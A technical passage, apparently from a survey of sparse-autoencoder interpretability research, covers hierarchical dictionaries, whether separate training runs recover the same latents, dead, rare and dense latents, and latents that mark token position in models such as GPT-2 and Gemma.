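Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, published in May, build the hierarchy into the dictionary. They assign most latents a parent, and a child latent can fire only when its parent does:

output of child = (child's own activation) × (1 if the parent is active, otherwise 0).

This rules out the silent parent in the earlier example, because silencing the parent would also silence the child. The rule alone still allows partial absorption, because the parent could be only weakly active. The loss therefore also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activation, much as in Matryoshka training.

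Cao and colleagues argue that the firing rule isn't enough to establish a meaningful hierarchy either. In one of their dictionaries, a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever another latent fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time latent was only weakly active on those words, and the two concepts are unrelated. They therefore also require the columns of both latents to point toward the child's concept, whose direction they estimate with a linear probe.

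During training, the program periodically moves unused children to parents that are often active or whose inputs the dictionary reconstructs badly. So the tree depends partly on where the dictionary needs more latents, and the researchers don't have to specify the hierarchy in advance.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAE had about as little absorption and splitting as Matryoshka, and less than TopK. It also reconstructed activations better than both. More of its parent and child pairs met the two conditions than in the other designs, although this comparison favors Tree SAE because the team designed it to meet them. Its main drawback was that it had more dead latents, which the researchers attribute to its rigid structure. Some pairs also remained unrelated.

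Each latent has only one parent, which may be too restrictive. For example, "short" begins with S and is also an adjective. If its latent is a child of the "S" latent, the rule keeps the "S" latent active, but the "short" latent could still absorb a general adjective feature. Matryoshka training doesn't have this restriction, because a later latent can have several parents in the smaller groups.

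### When the network itself merges the features

All these errors are measured against features that the researcher specified. In artificial data, those features are correct by construction. In a language model, however, a latent that seems to mix two concepts might accurately represent a single feature of the network. Makelov and colleagues caution that name order might not belong to the sparsest accurate description of their model's activations, so the ten or more latents for it might not be a failure.

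Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of inputs, so the set of inputs that makes a latent fire is always a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. By this definition, a latent is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary. They also show that some human concepts can't have a latent of their own. With a ReLU encoder, a single latent fires on one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for other animals surround those for dogs, no flat boundary can separate the dogs from the other animals, however long the autoencoder trains.

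The experiment on "short" is evidence against this defense for that word, though the defense is plausible in principle. The "S" probe, trained on many words, also works on "short", and the latent for "short" affects the model's answer through the same direction. The network therefore seems to use a common "S" feature for "short" and other words, even though no single latent in the dictionary covers them all.

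The evidence on name order supports the same conclusion, though less directly. Makelov and colleagues also built a dictionary by hand, with one vector for each of the two orders, computed by averaging activations. Swapping one vector for the other changed the model's behavior in nearly the same way as reversing the names in the sentence. Two vectors are therefore enough to control this property, although the smaller groups could still reflect differences that matter elsewhere in the model. To find out, researchers would need to vary the groups separately and check whether later layers respond differently.

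## Whether separate training runs find the same features

If a network's activations are sums of atomic features, two dictionaries trained on those activations should contain the same features. Even if the training objective favors compounds, both runs should learn the same compounds. A latent that appears in only one run may therefore result from the dictionary's random initial weights. Peng and colleagues found partial agreement between dictionaries that differed in width or training text. Most of the experiments below change only the random seed, so they test uniqueness more directly.

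### How to match latents

Latents have no fixed order, so the twelfth latent in one run need not correspond to the twelfth in another. The simplest comparison pairs each column of the first dictionary with the most similar column of the second. Several latents can then share a partner, so if the first dictionary has three base64 latents and the second has one, all three may count as matched. One-to-one matching prevents this by using each latent at most once. It chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. With either method, researchers usually count a pair as the same feature if its cosine similarity is at least 0.7.

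Two latents with the same decoder column can still fire on different inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) therefore compute one matching from the decoder columns and another from the encoder rows. They call a latent shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

An early research update, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, suggested that latents fall into two groups. It compared dictionaries of 256 to 8,192 latents, trained on an MLP layer with 128 neurons, and scored each latent by its highest similarity to any latent in a larger dictionary. The scores peaked near 1 and near 0.3. Random vectors produced almost the same lower peak, so the latents in that peak had no real counterpart. They might have been dead, fitted to noise, or meaningful but missing from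 the larger dictionary. More than 90% of latents recurred at width 256 and less than 25% at width 4,096, although the number of recurring latents rose.

### Why one comparison gives 30% and another 94%

Paulo and Belrose found two similar peaks in larger models, but many latents belonged to the lower one. Their dictionaries were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. Leask and colleagues used a looser rule and found far more agreement between two GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width. Shi and colleagues give that width as 3,072.

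| Model and layer type | Latents | Design | Matching rule | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MLP | About 131,000 | TopK | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Pythia 160M, MLP | 32,768 | TopK | One-to-one, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| GPT-2 small, residual stream | 3,072 | ReLU with L1 | Most similar decoder column | 94% |

Width probably explains part of the gap, since Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they widened their dictionaries for Pythia. The training objective also matters. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared several designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. They call a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of other runs and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%.

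| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The L1 dictionary was the most stable but reconstructed activations worst. One possible reason is that L1 distinguishes between codes that TopK treats as equal. When a TopK code uses fewer than K columns, replacing one column with two at 45 degrees to it does not increase the loss, whereas an L1 penalty would rise by 41%.

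This would also explain why a larger budget of active latents reduces agreement. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK dictionaries of 8,192 latents at each of three budgets on Pythia 70M. The share of latents that recurred in both other runs was about 64% with 64 active latents, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. The largest budget is half the layer's 512 dimensions, so it barely restricts which columns the dictionary can use. Most latents in the dictionaries with that budget hardly ever fired, but only about 16% of the rest were stable.

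The matching rule seems to matter less than one might expect. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from matching each latent to its most similar decoder column to one-to-one matching, the set of matched latents hardly changed. Requiring the encoder rows to match as well is stricter, though Paulo and Belrose found that encoder and decoder similarities were strongly correlated. These comparisons don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause, because the models and layers also differed.

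Dictionaries can learn to reconstruct activations well with far less training than they need to find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. The share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% after 5 million training tokens to 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. But more training doesn't remove all disagreement. In the main GPT-2 setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

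Researchers also disagree about which designs are most stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency score of 0.80 for TopK dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, note that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 in selected settings, the opposite of what Paulo and Belrose found. Paulo and Belrose suggest that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. The score of 0.80 is also an average similarity rather than the share of latents that match, so a dictionary would score about the same if 72% of its latents had perfect matches and the rest had similarities of 0.3.

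### What recurs and what does not

For their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few were close to this average. Many recurred in almost every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

The unstable latents fired on an average of 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, and responded more often to spelling, punctuation or capitalization. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. The researchers switched off random samples from each group, taking four times as many unstable latents to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Most of the useful signal was therefore in latents that other runs also found.

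How often a latent fires is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it will recur in another training run. Lim and colleagues tried to predict recurrence from a single run and scored each predictor on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Firing frequency scored only 0.61. A latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary scored 0.82, and latents in crowded regions were more likely to recur. The researchers had expected the opposite, because there seemed to be more ways to arrange the columns in a crowded region.

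Latents that don't recur can still be easy to interpret. One latent in the Pythia dictionaries fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it fired, but the latent matched to it in another run had a similarity of only about 0.1. Even when Paulo and Belrose compared nine runs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run, so a single run can miss many interpretable features.

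The columns of unstable latents are less scattered than you would expect of latents that don't recur across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues estimated that they span about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions of the subspace they span in one run also fitted the unstable latents of other runs well, so the runs may be dividing the same region of activation space in different ways.

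An artificial example shows how this could happen. The researchers generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, of which 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Separate runs nearly always recovered the 80. A latent for the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of recurring in another run, because many different sets of dictionary columns describe a plane equally well. Curved features can similarly be described by many different sets of columns.

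However, the subspace in GPT-2 has more than 450 dimensions, and two random subspaces of that size would already overlap a great deal. The close fit between runs suggests more than chance, but the columns might line up only because dictionaries favor directions in which activations vary most. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that every unstable latent arises from an ambiguous choice of directions.

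They also trained dictionaries on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, a control missing from Peng and colleagues' persistence results. Few of these latents were stable across runs, although their automated descriptions could still score highly. The agreement between runs therefore depends on something the language model learned, not just on the text and the autoencoder.

### Whether matched latents do the same thing

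Two latents with a similarity of 0.7 can still affect a model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed its match's contribution, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and width. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

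One can calculate the same error at the layer where the latents act. It is

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*,

where *c* is the similarity of the columns, *ρ* is the similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Suppose that both latents fire equally strongly on exactly the same tokens, so *r* and *ρ* are 1. At *c* = 0.7 the error is 0.6, more than twice the limit. The columns would need a similarity of at least 0.875 to pass.

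The usual threshold is better at identifying latents that detect the same thing. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries with 64 or 128 active latents, the activations of stable latents and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches had almost no correlation. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) also reports that pairing latents by the images that activate them, instead of by their columns, left its ranking of architectures unchanged.

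### Stability from a shared starting point

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to make dictionaries more stable by limiting where their columns can point. Each column must be a weighted average of real activations. In practice, the method uses 32,000 cluster centers to summarize the activations and averages those instead. A relaxed version lets columns move a short distance from these averages. On DINOv2, the relaxed dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for TopK, and reconstructed activations almost as well.

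But every run started its dictionary columns at the same cluster centers in the same order, so the dictionaries were identical before training. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilization, where runs that start with different dictionaries become more similar during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result.

They separated the two by giving ordinary TopK dictionaries the same starting columns and letting the columns move freely. The table shows the average distance between matched columns, where 0 means identical directions.

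| Dictionary | DINOv2 | Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the archetypal restriction made the final dictionaries less alike. In a separate test on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave the archetypal dictionaries random starts too. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a column to the nearest column in the other run was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. These experiments used one set of training parameters, only images of rabbits, and one layer of one language model. They don't rule out other benefits of the archetypal design.

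The same problem may affect comparisons that use public dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. They suspect the shared seed explains some of the agreement other researchers found between dictionaries for adjacent layers.

### What disagreement implies about the network

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs must converge on the same features as their data increase if four conditions hold: the runs have the same objective, their samples represent the same overall data, training finds a dictionary with nearly the lowest possible loss, and all the dictionaries with the lowest loss contain the same features. When two well-trained runs disagree, at least one condition has failed, but the disagreement doesn't show which one.

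Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to a failure of the third condition, because the loss has many local minima where training can stop. In that case, the network could have a unique set of atoms that training fails to find. The artificial features in a plane violate the fourth condition, since they exist but sparse reconstruction can't single out their directions. Disagreement between runs therefore shows that one run's dictionary is not a unique list of atomic features, but it doesn't show that the network lacks them.

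Agreement between runs is also limited evidence that features are atomic, because every run may learn a composite latent, such as one for "blue square", if it lowers the loss. Leask and colleagues broke an Einstein latent into parts, and it came from a wider dictionary trained in the same way as the GPT-2 dictionaries with 94% agreement. The fragmented latents for name order in GPT-2 also tended to recur across seeds.

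Stable latents can still be useful to an analyst who doesn't know whether they are atomic. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the columns from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the columns most likely to recur to initialize new dictionaries. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones, and their latents were more likely to appear in other runs.

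## What feature densities show about rare, dense and position-marking features

Latents that fail to recur across training runs tend to fire rarely. A latent's feature density, which is easy to measure, is the fraction of tokens on which it fires. A latent that fires on 10,000 of 10 million tokens has a density of 0.001. Densities within one dictionary can range from about one half to less than one in ten million, so researchers plot a histogram of their base-10 logarithms. On this scale, 0.001 becomes −3, and a single firing in 10 million tokens becomes −7. The height of each bar is the number of latents in an interval, such as −4 to −3.

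Suppose that a dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 16,000 have a density of 0.002, 20 have a density of 0.4, and 364 have a density of 10⁻⁷. A histogram of log₁₀ density has a tall bar near −2.7 and much shorter ones near −0.4 and −7. The densities of all latents add up to the average number active per token (L0), so each group's contribution to L0 can be calculated from the histogram. The 16,000 ordinary latents contribute 32 active latents per token, and the rare ones contribute almost none. The 20 dense latents contribute 8, which is 20% of L0, although they make up only about 0.1% of the dictionary.

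A latent that never fires has a density of zero, which can't be plotted on a logarithmic scale, so researchers count these dead latents separately. The count depends on the sample. If a latent has a density of 10⁻⁶ and its firings are independent, it has a 37% chance of not firing in a million tokens and being counted as dead.

Bricken and colleagues used these histograms to compare training runs by how many latents each run recovered and how rare the rarest were. They kept finding rarer latents as they widened the dictionary, which suggested to them that they had not found all the features of even a one-layer model.

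### Why latents die and how researchers revive them

A dead latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so its weights get no gradient and it can recover only when other parts of the dictionary change. Bricken and colleagues therefore reset dead latents, a step they called resampling. At four points in training, they took each latent that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and pointed its encoder row and decoder column at a randomly drawn activation, favoring badly reconstructed ones. They made the encoder row short so that the latent would at first fire only weakly and on similar inputs, but the loss still jumped after each round.

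Gao and colleagues instead use an auxiliary loss, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applied it to a dictionary of 9,216 latents for Gemini text embeddings. With 64 active latents per text, the average number of dead latents fell from 2,713 to 38.

The auxiliary loss works much less well on some other networks. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK dictionaries with identical settings and found almost no dead latents for GPT-2 but 72% for AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation, **μ**. Before training, when the offsets are zero, the input to a latent with encoder row **e** is

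**e** · **x** = **e** · **μ** + **e** · (**x** − **μ**).

The first term is the same for every input. If it is large and negative, no input can make the latent fire, and if it is large and positive, the latent fires on everything. The researchers measure the problem by γ, the length of **μ** divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For 100,000 inputs, they estimate that the share of latents whose input is always negative is

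Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 8% at γ = 3 and 39% at γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. A TopK dictionary loses more, because latents with a moderately positive constant never rank among the strongest. With 8,192 latents and 64 active, the corresponding estimate at γ = 15 is 98%, which is also the share that the team measured for AlphaFold3 before training.

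Latents whose input is always negative stay dead until training gradually learns **μ** as an offset, which takes too long when γ is high. The auxiliary loss doesn't help them because, as *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) explains, its ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and they still receive no gradient. The paper's remedy is a leaky ReLU, which gives them a small gradient. Simon and colleagues found it simpler to subtract the average activation before training, which cut the initial share of dead latents for AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%.

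Dead latents are therefore weak evidence of how many features a network has. Latents can die because the activations are off-center, and revival methods can hide a real surplus of latents, as they may have done in the widest Gemini dictionary of Peng and colleagues. For every language model they tested, Simon and colleagues could train a dictionary without dead latents.

### The extremely rare latents of 2023

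Many of Bricken and colleagues' histograms of feature density had two peaks. In one dictionary, the peaks were near 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁷. Almost all the latents they inspected in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none in the rarer group were. The team called the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and considered it an artifact of training. They also suspected it might explain why latents fall into two groups when researchers match them across dictionaries.

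Resampling would have missed most of these latents. The team checked 12,500 steps of 8,192 activations each, or about 102 million activations in total. A latent with a density of 10⁻⁷ would have fired about ten times in that span, so it would not have counted as dead even though it was useless in practice.

In a replication published with the same paper, Neel Nanda found a stranger version of the cluster in a dictionary trained on the MLP layer of another one-layer language model. The dictionary had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents had densities below 10⁻⁴. Nearly all of these low-density latents had encoder rows pointing in the same direction, although their decoder columns pointed in many different directions. On one input, 95% of them fired together. A dictionary trained from another random seed had a similar cluster with almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda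 took as a sign that the direction was a real property of the model. When Nanda forced a new dictionary to avoid that direction, a cluster formed around a different one.

A reader of the replication suggested that the latents were still in the process of dying. A latent's weights receive a gradient only when it fires, so the rarer it becomes, the more slowly it changes. Each time a useless latent fires, the L1 penalty pushes its encoder row away from the activation that triggered it. Over many firings, this should move the encoder rows of all such latents toward a direction in which almost no activation makes them fire. This process doesn't push their decoder columns toward a common direction. The encoder direction depends on the shape of the activations, so runs with different seeds would find the same one. If training is prevented from using that direction, there may be another that works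 nearly as well.

This explanation accounts for most of what Nanda saw and fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that longer training kills more of these latents. But it predicts that the latents should keep getting rarer, and in Nanda's run their densities rose after about 1.6 billion tokens, from below 10⁻⁵ to between 10⁻⁴·⁵ and 10⁻⁴. Nanda was also resetting the rarest latents at regular intervals, so it is hard to tell how their densities would have changed without the resets. A better test would track the densities of a random sample of rare latents through training without resetting them.

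Artificial data gives the explanation some indirect support. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, found that when few latents could be active at once, many seemed dead in BatchTopK and especially Matryoshka dictionaries, though they still fired occasionally. *SynthSAEBench* interprets this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

If the explanation is right, the replication shows that agreement between seeds can be misleading evidence of a feature. The shared direction would reflect a real property of the activations, which is where they don't lie, but it wouldn't represent anything in the text.

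A low density alone doesn't make a latent an artifact, because some features are rare. Comparing a latent's encoder vector **e** with its decoder column **d** helps to tell rare features from artifacts. If a feature has strength *a* along **d**, the latent should fire at about *a* to reconstruct it, which requires **e** · **d** to be close to 1 when the offsets are small. In the dictionaries from 2023, ordinary latents had values near 1, while those in the rare cluster were spread widely around 0. A latent in the rare cluster therefore usually added something unrelated to what it had detected.

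### Dense latents come in opposite pairs

The latents at the other end of the histogram fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. They are hard to interpret from examples because the examples have little in common. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied them mainly in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, and counted a latent as dense if it fired on more than 10% of tokens.

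Many of the dense latents formed pairs with nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the team compared each latent *i* with every other latent *j* and calculated

max over *j* ≠ *i* of cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ) × cos(**d**ᵢ, **d**ⱼ).

If two latents' encoder rows have a similarity of −0.96, and so do their decoder columns, the pair scores 0.92. Near-duplicates would score just as high, but the team checked for them and found none. Most latents with densities above 0.3 scored over 0.9. The same pattern appeared in TopK dictionaries and in GPT-2.

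*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives these pairs from the training objective. Latents can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions around the dictionary's offset needs one latent for each side. Suppose the quantity is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the offset is 0, one latent can reconstruct it with an average L1 penalty of 5λ. Moving the offset to 5 requires two opposite latents, each active on half the tokens, but lowers the average penalty to 2.5λ.

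With a weak penalty, the best offset is the median. If the quantity takes its lowest value on more than half of the tokens, the median is that value and one latent is enough. Otherwise, the best dictionary has two opposite latents. Neither is active on more than half of the tokens, which matches the upper limit on the densities Sun and colleagues observed. Dorrell also shows that more than two latents never help in this one-dimensional case, even if some values form a distant clump.

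The derivation uses an L1 penalty, whereas Gemma Scope penalizes L0. With exact reconstruction, a single latent and the pair would have the same L0, because one latent is active on each token either way. But a dictionary can lower L0 by not reconstructing values close to the offset. If it leaves out values within 1 of the offset, a single latent is inactive on 10% of tokens, while both latents in the pair are inactive on 20%. So an L0 penalty can favor the pair too.

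The pairs are thus a product of the sparse code. Dorrell notes that they disappear in dictionaries whose latents can be negative. The quantity a pair describes could still be real.

### What happens when the dense directions are removed

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the activations or from the training procedure. They trained a TopK dictionary on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, found the subspace spanned by its dense latents, and removed that subspace from all the activations. A new dictionary trained on what was left contained almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents still formed. The results were the same for dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. They also found that the number of dense latents stayed constant after the early part of training, so longer training would not have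 removed them.

The extremely rare latents did the opposite, forming a new cluster when Nanda blocked the first. This contrast is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but it doesn't show that the network uses those directions. The dense subspace probably contains more of the activations' variance than the control subspace, so a stronger control would have removed ordinary directions with the same total variance.

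The team next looked for what the dense latents represent and sorted them into six classes.

| Class | How the researchers identified it | Evidence of an effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlates with distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | None reported |
| Context-binding | Steering toward a latent changes the topic as predicted in over 75% of the cases where it changes | Steering |
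| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder row lies in directions with little direct effect on the next token | Removing some of these directions changes how certain the model is |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it promotes or suppresses most begin with the same character | Calculated from the model's weights |
| Meaningful-word | Fires on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than on function words | None reported |
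| Principal component | Similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | None reported |

The mechanism is clearest for the nullspace latents. Before a language model predicts the next token, a final normalization step rescales the residual stream. A component that promotes no particular token can still make the whole vector longer, so rescaling shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less certain. Removing one such direction changed the model's certainty much more than removing randomly chosen directions did. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held the rescaling fixed, as expected if the effect works through normalization.

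The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that each latent has a fixed meaning. In one text, the two members of a pair fired on facts about a casino and on the search for a buyer. In another, they fired on healthcare and on a press conference. The team steered Gemma toward one member of a pair and used another language model to judge which member's examples the resulting text resembled. For the best pairs, the judgments were uncertain in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The pair may track which of two current topics is active, whatever those topics are. But the team could not rule out a general meaning too abstract to describe.

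### Artifacts or badly described signals

The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and some of the rest may be artifacts. Simon and colleagues showed that a large average activation makes some latents fire on every input before training starts. Sun and colleagues found that a group of dense latents points along the dictionary's offset, and these may partly serve the same function as the offset. They also suspect that some dense latents add up many sparse features rather than represent a dense one.

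Dense latents can be even harder to interpret in other networks. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studied a model of protein structure, found that almost none of the latents in a high-frequency group had a clear interpretation. The researchers then focused on less active latents.

Even when the signals are real, a sparse dictionary may find the wrong axes for them. Suppose two independent quantities are normally distributed with the same variance, and both matter on every token. A dictionary could represent them with four latents, arranged in two opposite pairs. Rotating all four together by any angle would leave reconstruction error, L0 and L1 unchanged, because the joint distribution is the same after rotation. The loss would therefore be no lower for latents aligned with the original quantities. Sun and colleagues had this kind of trouble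 with sentence position and paragraph position, which often correlated with the same latents.

The evidence is therefore stronger for a dense subspace than for the individual latents that describe it. Some researchers have tried to remove dense latents with an extra penalty, but the dictionary would then have to either omit the subspace or describe it with many sparser latents. A separate dense channel, like the one Engels and colleagues proposed for unexplained error, would avoid both problems but would not determine which axes to use.

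### Markers of position

A language model represents much besides the subject of the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, mentions low-level bookkeeping such as the part of speech of the current word and the length of a line. The researchers identified a small set of directions for concepts that a model can put into words and reason with. Most of the model's features lay outside this set. When the researchers suppressed the set, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that we should not expect most latents in a dictionary to stand for ideas the model could discuss, though features outside the set aren't necessarily bookkeeping.

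Position is the easiest kind of bookkeeping to study, and GPT-2 small offers an unusually clean case. Before its first layer, the residual stream is the sum of one vector for the token and one for its position. With 50,257 possible tokens and the 128 positions that the dictionary was trained on, there are about 6.4 million possible activations, and one can calculate all of them. In 2024, two researchers did this for a dictionary of 24,576 latents. They gave each latent a position score,

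max over positions *p* of ( average over tokens *t* of *f*ᵢ(*t*, *p*) ),

where *f*ᵢ(*t*, *p*) is the latent's activation for token *t* at position *p*. Only about 50 latents had high scores. Each of these fired over a limited range of positions, whatever the token. To find the latents for a given token, the researchers averaged over positions instead. A few latents fired strongly and about equally at every position, so they represented the token. Others fired more weakly and only in certain ranges, and these were the position latents again.

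A high position score can be misleading, because it measures how active a latent is and not how much its activity depends on position. A latent that fires on half of all tokens at every position would score higher than most. Another proposal is to calculate how much of the variance in a latent's activation position alone explains:

(variance across positions of the latent's average activation) / (total variance of its activation).

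If this share is close to 0% or 100% for every latent, the dictionary has supposedly separated position from meaning. Values in between would indicate that some latents mix the two.

However, the proposal misses some cases. The table shows four hypothetical latents in texts of 128 tokens, each of which fires with strength 1 or not at all. "Prepositions" means a group of words that makes up 5% of the tokens at every position. The last column shows the variance that depends on the combination of token and position.

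| The latent fires on | Position score | Explained by position | Explained by token | Explained only by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any token in the first 16 positions | 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half of all tokens, at any position | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prepositions at any position | 0.05 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Prepositions in the first 16 positions | 0.05 | 4% | 12% | 84% |

The last latent never fires after position 16, but position alone explains only 4% of its variance because most early tokens aren't prepositions. One would probably classify it as a preposition latent, but the final column shows that it depends on both token and position. One can calculate that column exactly at GPT-2's first layer, but has to estimate it from samples in later layers, where activations also depend on the surrounding text.

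Sun and colleagues used a different test to find dense latents that track position. On 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they measured how far each activation extended along a latent's decoder column. They calculated the rank correlation between this value and the distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text, and counted a latent as a position latent if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents for position in a sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

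This test finds directions that rise or fall steadily with distance. It would miss a latent that fires only in the middle of a range, as many position latents in GPT-2 do, because the rise and the fall cancel in the correlation. The variance test would find such a latent.

### A direction that matters only at the first token

A dictionary can also contain position information that has little effect on the model. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues compared an ordinary dictionary for GPT-2 small with one trained on the model's output. They trained the second by replacing one layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and running the rest of the model. The loss penalized changes in the model's predictions and in the activations of later layers, but not reconstruction errors at the replaced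 layer.

In a two-dimensional map of the columns of both dictionaries at layer 10, one region contained 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and only 2 from the other. The 593 latents, some of them interpretable, had no common subject, but their columns all pointed partly away from the direction of greatest variance in the activations. The first token of every text has an extremely large value in almost exactly that direction, and end-of-text markers have smaller outlying values in it.

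The researchers then tested whether the direction matters at other positions. For every token after the first, they replaced the activation's value along this direction with the value from a different text. The model's predictions barely changed (divergence 0.01). Replacing the value along any of the other 29 directions with the greatest variance had a larger effect. The dictionary trained on the output reproduced the direction almost perfectly at the first token (correlation 0.996) but poorly elsewhere (correlation 0.262).

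The difference arises because squared error penalizes the ordinary dictionary for failing to reproduce variation along this direction at any position, whether or not the model uses that variation. The 593 latents were about 1.3% of the dictionary's initial 46,080. Some had interpretable firing patterns, but the latents' columns also contained a component with almost no effect on the model. An analyst who took a latent's whole column as the feature's direction would include that component.

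Training a dictionary on the output doesn't remove position markers in general. At layer 6, one region of the map, where many latents fired at positions late in the text, had 91 latents from the ordinary dictionary and 18 from the one trained on the output. But another region, where most latents fired on end-of-text markers, had 2 from the ordinary dictionary and 48 from the one trained on the output.

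### Finding a marker behind a plausible description

Some latents in the late-position region seemed at first to respond to miscellaneous tokens, but they did so only late in the text. Someone describing such a latent from its strongest examples could easily name the tokens and overlook their position.

The most direct way to check whether a latent depends on position is to move the same words to a different place. If a latent for prepositions stops firing when the same sentence appears 500 tokens later, its description is incomplete. The filler text before the sentence could also affect the latent, so the test needs several different fillers. The reverse check keeps the position and changes the words. Sun and colleagues ran a related test by inserting extra line breaks into a paragraph. The breaks did not affect a latent that had seemed to measure distance from the last line break, which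 suggests that it tracks real paragraphs rather than formatting.

Testing positions beyond those used in training also helps. In the study of GPT-2's first layer, position latents past position 128 fired as if the tokens were much earlier in the text, and latents for particular tokens became unreliable. One that normally fired on arrows, such as "->", also fired on the word fragment "leep". The cause was interference from position vectors that the dictionary had never learned to separate from tokens. Many newer models encode position without adding a vector to the residual stream and may not have this problem.

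These checks would all have missed the component that Braun and colleagues found, because it was in the decoder columns, not the firing patterns. Finding it requires comparing the columns with the directions that mark position, then changing the activation along the shared part and measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

### Whether a position latent can be atomic

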